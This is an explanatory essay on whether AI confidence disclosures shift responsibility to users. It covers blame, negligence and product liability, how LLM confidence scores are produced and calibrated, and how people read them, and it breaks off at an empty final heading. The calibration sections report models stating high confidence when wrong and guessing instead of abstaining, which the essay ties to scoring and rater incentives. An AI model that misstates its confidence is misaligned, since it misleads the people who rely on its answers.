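# Whether AI confidence disclosures transfer responsibility to human users

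## What a confidence disclosure is and what it would mean to transfer responsibility

A confidence disclosure is any statement by an AI system or its maker about how likely the system's output is to be right, such as a percentage beside a diagnosis or a line of small print under a chat window. Such statements can help people decide when to follow the system and when to trust their own judgment. After something has gone wrong, they can also be used to argue that the person who acted on the output was warned and went ahead anyway, so that person, not the maker, should be held responsible for the result.

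### The four forms

The most exact form of confidence disclosure is a number. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives each building block of a protein a confidence score between 0 and 100. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts AlphaFold's predictions, teaches users that a score above 90 typically means high accuracy in both the protein's backbone and its side chains, while a score above 70 usually means a correct backbone with some side chains out of place. The score estimates the prediction's accuracy, not the probability that the prediction is right. "85% confident" is a stronger claim because anyone with a record of the outcomes can check whether 85 in 100 such outputs were correct.

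Makers often turn the confidence score into a category label. Prilusky's *Template:ModelConfidence*, a page of the online encyclopedia Proteopedia, labels AlphaFold scores above 90 "very high", those from 70 to 90 "confident", those from 50 to 70 "low" and those below 50 "very low". Labels are quick to read, but they distort differences near a boundary. Scores of 69 and 71 get different labels, while 71 and 89 get the same one. For this reason, UCSF's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*, a guide to software for viewing molecules, discourages using a single colour for each broad band.

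A chatbot can also express uncertainty in the sentence itself, as in "I'm not sure, but...". *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier study in which this first-person wording reduced people's reliance on incorrect suggestions. However, the tone of an answer is weak evidence of its accuracy. OpenAI warns in its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that ChatGPT may express high confidence even when it is wrong.

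The same page asks users to "check important information". A general warning like this becomes a standing disclaimer when it accompanies every output. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic similarly asks users to scrutinise any high-stakes advice from its chatbot. In 2023, people argued about how such a warning affects responsibility after a lawyer gave a court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Many held that the lawyer should have read the notice shown on every page of the interface. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, quoted the notice in full, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and called it clearly inadequate.

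### A missed bleed, and three kinds of responsibility

An imaginary hospital uses AI to read head scans. A patient comes in after a fall, and the software displays "no bleed, 85% confident". The doctor looks at the scan, agrees and sends the patient home. But there was a bleed, and the patient, who never saw the number, suffers brain damage. The company that built the software is the developer, the hospital that put it to use is the deployer, the doctor who acted on its output is the user, and the patient is a third party. If the 85% is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of outputs that turn out right, then 15 of every 100 patients with this result do have a bleed.

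Someone described as responsible for an injury may have caused it, deserve blame for it or owe damages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates cause from blame with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. The person caused the explosion but may deserve no blame if they had no reason to expect it.

A hospital can also owe damages without being to blame. Suppose that the hospital is in England and belongs to an NHS Trust, a public body that provides health care, and that the Trust tested the software and trained its staff properly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, considered this situation in its 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Trust could be liable for a fault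 in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, because it owes patients a duty that it cannot delegate to a supplier. The Trust would have to pay the damages and then seek a contribution from the developer.

A person can also deserve blame without owing damages. If the doctor never opened the scan, but the bleed was so severe that no treatment would have helped, she deserves blame for carelessness even though she did not cause the injury.

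A disclosure might therefore shift one kind of responsibility without shifting the others. Displaying "85%" may change how much blame the doctor deserves and, separately, what a court orders someone to pay, but the software still played a part in causing the injury. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, caution against equating moral with legal responsibility, since legal definitions vary between areas of law and countries.

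### What it takes to deserve blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if they had control over it and knew what it involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing (starting a treadmill, not switching on a light), what makes it wrong, what might follow and what he could do instead.

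So a disclosure can make the doctor blameworthy only if it is true, she notices and understands it, and she has a better option.

The accuracy of a confidence figure matters most when an error would make the risk look smaller than it is. If only 70 of every 100 scans marked "85% confident" are free of bleeding, the doctor thinks the risk is half what it is, and the false number helps excuse her. A figure that overstates the risk may not excuse her at all. Some philosophers tie blame to what people believe they are doing, whether or not they are right. On that view, a doctor who reads "40% confident", thinks it wrong to send the patient home and does so anyway deserves blame, even if the true figure was 95%.

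Cases where someone fails to notice a warning are harder to settle. John, for example, might have walked past a conspicuous sign that said "Caution: activates treadmill" without reading it. Most philosophers accept that ignorance is no full excuse when it is the person's own fault, but they disagree about when it is. One group argues that John deserves blame for not reading the sign only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong and what might result. If he did not know, he is to blame only if his ignorance came from an earlier lapse that meets the same test. Applied strictly, this argument excuses many people who overlook warnings. Others reply with the example of a babysitter who forgets that a child has an allergy and serves the wrong food. She isn't thinking of the danger, yet she seems to deserve blame. A regular chatbot user is in much the same position, because she would agree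 if asked that the chatbot makes mistakes but may not think of it while reading an answer.

Philosophers also disagree about how specific the knowledge must be. Some require a belief that this kind of harm might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. "AI can make mistakes" gives users at most the general belief, while "85% confident" beside a particular scan comes closer to giving them the specific one.

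Even so, a doctor who reads the number correctly may not know what to do with it. A low confidence score could come from a scan that experts would disagree about or from one unlike anything in the software's training data, and a percentage alone doesn't show which. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs what an AI prescribing system should show when it refers each kind of case to them. When the medical evidence was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted a summary of competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. The share wanting no recommendation rose to 46.9% when the case was outside the system's experience.

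The doctor has control only if she has a better option, such as reading the scan again, asking a specialist, repeating the scan or keeping the patient overnight. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person responsible for averting a risk needs the power to affect it, along with knowledge and self-control. Unattractive options count, but "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, do not. If the hospital has no specialist on call, no free scanner and no spare bed, the doctor knows about the danger from the 15% figure but cannot avert it. A standing disclaimer has the further weakness that it accompanies right and wrong outputs alike, so it gives her no reason to check one scan more closely than another.

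*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how a lack of options affects people's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each of ten emergencies. The screen showed six actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash. People with a single selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but they rarely did. The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, not how much blame they deserved, but it fits the idea that a choice between agreeing and doing nothing is a poor basis for blame.

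Some philosophers deny that blame requires an alternative. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who acts for his own reasons while someone else stands ready to force him if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. The example applies less well to a doctor who would have checked the scan if she could. Unlike Jones, she acted as she did because she had no alternative.

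A disclosure that passes all of these tests makes the doctor responsible, but it does not necessarily make the developer less responsible. Sterz and colleagues' definition allows several people to be responsible for the same risk. Responsibility transfers only if the doctor's share rises and the developer's falls. In the drone experiment, participants' ratings of the developer did not differ significantly with the number of actions they had.

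LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians to rate, from 0 to 5, how responsible five parties were for harm to a patient from a drug that an AI system had prescribed. In the versions of the scenario where the system had communicated its confidence and referred the case, and the clinician had agreed, respondents rated the clinician 0.16 points more responsible when that confidence was low than when it was high. Organisations received higher average ratings than individuals in every version. Patients received the lowest, although they had consented to the use of AI. These results do not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the system always referred the case when it communicated its confidence. The respondents were also clinicians, mostly from one hospital system, who had an interest in the answer.

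### Negligence and defective products

The patient could sue for negligence, which means careless conduct that injures someone. He would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid harming him. A&O Shearman note that a radiologist owes this duty whether she reads a scan with AI or with the naked eye. Breach means that the defendant's care fell below the required standard. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that, for a doctor in England, courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did, provided that the opinion withstands logical analysis. Causation depends on what would probably have happened with proper care. Damage is the injury itself, which must have been reasonably foreseeable.

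The 85% is mainly relevant to breach, as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done next. If responsible doctors would have relied on the reading, there was no breach, and the claim against the doctor fails even though the output was wrong. Clyde & Co expect patients in that position to seek redress from the companies that developed or supplied the tool. The taskforce's statement gives those patients some support. As Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports, the developer of a scan-reading application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. Doctors are also least able to correct such errors, however clearly the screen displays a percentage. The statement cites *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case, as an example of liability divided between a doctor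 and the supplier of a medical product.

Product liability starts from the condition of the product. In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law, sorts defects into three kinds, and CALI's open textbook *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces the definitions. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A corrupted copy of the hospital's software might qualify. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The patient might argue that the software should have withheld any "no bleed" reading below 95% and sent the scan to a specialist. A product has a warning defect when the same is true of reasonable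 instructions or warnings. This might apply if the developer knew that its software missed small bleeds and did not tell hospitals. Only manufacturing defects bring strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. Claims over design and warnings rest on a standard of reasonableness, as the law firm Reed Smith (1998) pointed out.

The patient must still prove causation and damage. H2O's *Products Liability*, another open textbook, adds that products can injure people even when they work exactly as they should. Software that reports calibrated confidence can do this, since 15 in 100 of its "85% confident" readings will be wrong even when it works as its developer intended. The patient would have to argue that the design or the warning was defective. An accurate percentage mainly answers the complaint about the warning, because a developer can state a risk accurately and still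 have had a safer design available.

In England the patient might not get that far. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but A&O Shearman report that the Act will generally apply to AI only where it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission's law-reform consultation, *Product liability*, covers digital products, but for now the patient's claim may depend on whether the hospital bought its AI as part of a scanner or as separate software.

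## How an AI system's stated confidence is produced and how accurate it is

The doctor in the hospital example cannot tell from "85%" how the software produced the number. Developers can generate such a number in at least four ways, and two methods applied to the same answer can give different figures.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier is software that sorts its inputs into fixed categories, such as "bleed" and "no bleed". Its neural network gives each category a raw score. A formula called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. If "no bleed" scores 1.73 points more than "bleed", softmax gives it 85%. These numbers look like probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that answers given 85% will be right 85% of the time.

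Language models, the systems behind chatbots, use the same formula to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". This works less well if the model reasons in writing first. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the reasoning contains "the answer should be: C", that sentence itself raises the probability of "C". Token probabilities are also hidden in many commercial models.

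Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust an answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a mistake. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although there is only one.

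Repeating a question exposes errors that a single answer hides. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test of easy questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and closely related versions of a question. The drawback is that every extra sample requires another run of the model.

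The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models to attach a whole number from 0 to 100 to each answer, with 25 meaning a random guess among four options. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text, like the answer itself. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the figures from models without special training in reasoning were multiples of 5, much like the round numbers people give.

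A model's stated confidence can also differ from what its internal workings indicate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence follows an almost unrelated internal signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate made it much better calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities predicted correctness much better.

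Token probabilities do not show the same advantage in larger models. Michael and colleagues compared them with stated confidence on GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar calibration, with stated confidence often slightly better calibrated. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities for models trained on human ratings. A developer therefore has to test the specific confidence number it displays, using the same model it sells.

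### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort outputs into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were right. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the total number of outputs, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of those that were right, and confₘ is their average stated confidence. The vertical bars mean that overconfidence and underconfidence count equally. The table shows an invented system with 100 outputs.

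| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the outputs gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 9 points, or an ECE of 0.09. A perfectly calibrated system would score 0.

The ECE depends on how the outputs are grouped. If the developer had put all 100 outputs into one group, the average confidence would have been 81% and the share right 76%, for an ECE of only 0.05, because the overconfidence in the upper groups would have partly cancelled the underconfidence in the lowest one. The ECE is also an average, so it can differ from the gap for a particular reading. When this system shows a doctor "75%", the gap is 15 points, compared with an average of 9.

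### Two calibrated systems, only one of them useful

Suppose two systems, A and B, are each right on 70 of the same 100 cases. System A displays "70%" every time. System B displays "95%" on 60 cases, of which 57 are right, and "32.5%" on the other 40, of which 13 are right. In every group, the stated confidence equals the share of cases the system got right, so both systems have an ECE of 0.

A doctor with time to recheck 40 cases would choose B's 40 low-confidence ones, which include 27 of its 30 errors. With A, she would have to choose at random, and her 40 cases would include 12 errors on average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general case, in which a system that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error but gives its right and wrong answers identical scores. The ability to give right answers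 higher scores than wrong ones is called discrimination.

A system can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. If it displayed "60%" on every right answer and "55%" on every wrong one, it would separate them perfectly, although neither percentage would match how often those answers were right.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. System A scores 0.21 and system B about 0.12, so the Brier score shows a difference between them that ECE does not.

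### Correcting the numbers

Developers can correct miscalibrated scores after training by running the system on held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that it was not trained on, and adjusting the scores to fit the results. Histogram binning groups similar scores and replaces each one with the share of answers in its group that were correct, so each future "75%" from the system in the table would become "60%". Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 would halve the 1.73-point lead of "no bleed" and lower its confidence from 85% to 70%.

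Temperature scaling became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks were becoming less well calibrated even as they became more accurate. The paper recommended it as the simplest and often the most effective remedy. But neither method adds information about individual cases, so either one could only replace system A's "70%" with another fixed number.

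A correction also depends on the cases used to fit it. Suppose the developer of the scan reader fitted its correction at a hospital where, of every 100 scans marked "no bleed, 85% confident", 85 were clear and 15 showed a bleed. The developer then sells the software to a trauma centre where the ratio of patients with bleeds to patients without is twice as high. If bleeds look the same on scans in both places, the trauma centre will have 30 bleeds for every 85 clear scans among those given that marking. The marking will be right only 74% of the time, but the doctor will still see "85%". Nobody will notice the error unless someone at the trauma centre compares the readings with what happened to the patients.

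A change of task can make stated confidence even less accurate. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also had to state the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. The researchers compared these stated probabilities with true probabilities from official American life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance that their guess was within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they gave an average of 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

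The models were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people. Subtracting 25 points from every confidence figure would nearly fix the one-year guesses, but it would cut confidence in the 20-year guesses to about 56% and triple the error there. This variation with difficulty is a serious problem for general-purpose chatbots, because their developers do not know what people will ask or how hard it will be.

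### How well calibrated language models are

Across all six sets of questions, the models in Michael and colleagues' study averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Models trained to reason before answering were better calibrated. On the life-expectancy questions, their average expected calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150 for the others, and their confidence tracked the true probability much more closely.

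ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words in books, and facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose confidence bore little relation to whether it was right. Five of the 15 had worse Brier scores than a system that guessed at random and always said "25%".

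More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly (82.7%), but Claude Opus 4.6 and both of the main GPT-5 settings had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had the lowest ECE, at 0.053. One volunteer is weak evidence of how people compare with models, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

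Models' stated confidence is much less accurate on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, for which Scale Labs calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists its figures for May 2026: 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The same Gemini model had an ECE of only 0.086, or 8.6 points, in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. The two measures differ because the exam's version squares the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. But the model also got only 46% of the exam questions right, and a difference this large fits the pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks. A developer's claim that its model is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless the developer names the task.

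### How often models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models fail to do so on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model did not get right and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

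Rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Scores from before October are not comparable with these because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

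A model that gives fewer wrong answers can also give fewer right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it got about 65 right and 17 wrong. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer Opus, while someone who will act on them unchecked has reason to prefer Carbon. A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model but still gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it could not get right.

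Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute models' errors to the way developers train and score them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. If its probabilities were consistently too high, lowering them would improve its predictions, so this stage tends to produce good calibration. It also produces errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

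Later training could teach the model to admit what it does not know, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of scoring. Human raters may also encourage overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound sure. Consistent with this, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards.

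As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points for a threshold of 75%. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 on average and does better to say "I don't know".

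Guessing is mathematically the best strategy under the usual scoring, but whether this scoring is the main reason models guess depends on how closely developers train for the tests. Some of the incentives have also changed. Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models now includes its factual test, on which a wrong answer cancels out a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Even so, guessing rates ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models tested within a few weeks of each other, which suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

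## How people interpret a stated confidence

A calibrated confidence score helps a doctor only if she interprets it as the developer intended. People often understand the same number or phrase differently, and when an answer includes no stated confidence, they form their own impression of the system's confidence.

### "70% of what?"

Weather forecasters have published percentages for decades, and many people still misread them. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of New Yorkers picked this reading from three options. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the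 time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. Begley's *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy* describes a later American study in which the psychologist Susan Joslyn put the share of people who know the correct meaning at about half.

When meteorologists give a percentage chance of rain, they allow that it may not rain at all. People who take the percentage as the share of the time or region that will get rain conclude that it certainly will. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the confusion on a missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage describes. Their example is a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought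 that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, and he learned this only after changing his wording.

Misreading the forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who understood it correctly said they would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for the "time" reading and 51% for the "region" reading. But a wrong decision about an umbrella matters less than a doctor's wrong decision about whether to send a patient home.

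"No bleed, 85% confident" doesn't specify what the 85% is a percentage of. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a confidence score, which estimates the chance that one prediction is right, from accuracy, which describes performance over many decisions. A doctor could easily mistake confidence for accuracy and assume that the software is right on 85% of all scans. She could also think that 85% of radiologists would agree. Even if she avoids both mistakes, she may think the figure describes patients like hers, when it describes every scan that received that score in the developer's tests. If her patient is much older than most of the people who had those scans, the true figure for him could be quite different.

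With a chatbot, it may also be unclear which part of the answer the score covers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, note that uncertainty can apply to a whole output or to a sentence, phrase or word within it. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95^10). The chatbot could accurately report either figure, the first for each claim or the second for the whole answer.

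### Words and numbers

A label such as "high confidence" leaves readers to guess what number it stands for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to prevent this by defining terms such as "very likely" (a probability above 90%) and "very unlikely" (below 10%).

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC defines them. The researchers showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. Among people who saw no definitions, 32% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely below the official minimum of 90%, and 51% gave a range for "very unlikely" that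 lay entirely above the official maximum of 10%. Other participants could open the official definitions at any time, but this hardly helped, as the shares were 27% and 52%.

Readers consistently placed the terms closer to 50% than the authors intended. A paper for an IPCC communication meeting (2016) reports the same pattern in every sample of a later study. In the hospital, this error would make the doctor too cautious. If the software displayed "very likely no bleed" and she took that to mean 75%, she would think the risk of a bleed was 25% when the developer meant less than 10%.

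Stating confidence in words rather than numbers has some advantages. Wintle, Fraser and Wills note in *Verbal Probabilities* that people commonly prefer words, and Budescu and colleagues point out that vague terms can accommodate disagreement between experts. But words can also create what Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that others understand the words as they do.

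A separate list of definitions is a weak remedy because readers often ignore it, as Wintle and colleagues observe. Putting the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", works much better, according to the IPCC meeting paper. Another approach is to base the definitions on how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built a set of definitions this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* and found it more effective than the IPCC's.

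The choice between two phrases for the same probability can also matter. The IPCC recommends describing improbable outcomes as "unlikely" rather than saying they have "a small probability". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) argues against negative terms like "unlikely". A developer faces the same choice between "bleed unlikely" and "small chance of a bleed", and the second may keep the doctor more aware of the danger. The wording also matters legally, because a warning must be understandable to be adequate.

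### Answers with no stated confidence

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence number or label, so users must judge their reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 academic or trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants could not see.

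In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher token probability 75% to 78% of the time. Participants gave the right answer the higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' token probabilities therefore contained useful information that their explanations did not convey.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the academic questions. This may be partly because the researchers included many hard questions to get a wide spread of token probabilities. The two models were right only 50% and 55% of the time, and someone used to better answers would expect more. The choice of questions does not explain why participants struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most had little expertise in the subjects, but even those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not significantly better at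 it.

Longer explanations made people more confident in GPT-3.5's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, with 179 people, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Other responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Confidence was highest for the long explanations and lowest for the bare answers. Participants rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer could therefore increase users' trust in its chatbot just by lengthening the explanations.

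People also tend to assume that a machine is more confident than a person would be. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The two performed identically, and neither stated its confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap remained when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" and removed the pictures of both agents, so that only the label differed. The gap was smaller (63 against 59) when the task was to say which of two countries had more people, and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

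Beliefs about ability explain at least part of the gap between how confident people think a robot is and how confident they think a person is. In another experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. When the two later performed equally well, participants still rated the first as more confident (59 versus 55). The gap between robot and person narrowed as people watched more choices, but it did not close. Participants in these experiments saw only choices, so it is uncertain how much the label "AI" would change how they read a written answer. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that developers could prevent inflated impressions by telling users how accurate the system is overall.

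### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also lower users' confidence by hedging. Kim and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight correctly. One group saw the answers without hedges. A second group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

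| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, and impersonal hedges on none. A fourth group, which saw no AI answers, got 74.2% of the questions right. First-person hedges therefore undid most of the harm from a search engine that was wrong half the time, but they made people less willing to use it.

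The evidence for always writing hedges in the first person is weaker than it looks. The group shown first-person hedges and the group shown impersonal ones differed significantly only in their desire to use the system. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, impersonal hedges had the larger effect, reducing agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop.

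The researchers placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people check the answers. Several participants said a hedge had prompted them to open the links or search the internet.

Steyvers and colleagues also examined how people respond when hedges track the model's uncertainty. In their second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's token probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, although their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. The result is promising, but it comes from sorting existing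 responses, and no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative.

### Borrowed confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li and colleagues asked 270 people to predict other people's incomes in three rounds of 40 decisions. Participants worked alone in the first round, with an AI that displayed its confidence in the second, and alone again in the third. In the second round, their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and the effect persisted in the third. Earlier studies found the same tendency in people who make decisions together, and researchers attribute it to imitation.

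Suppose the doctor is right about 70% of difficult scans and knows it. After months of seeing "95%" on the screen, she might feel 85% sure of her own readings without having become more accurate. If she and the software disagreed, she could no longer rely on following whichever was more confident. If they agreed, her confidence would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because some of it would have come from the software.

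Confidence moved less towards the AI's among participants who learned after each decision whether it had been right. This suggests that feedback can protect people from an AI's misleading confidence, and a more recent experiment supports that idea.

### Learning to correct a misleading score

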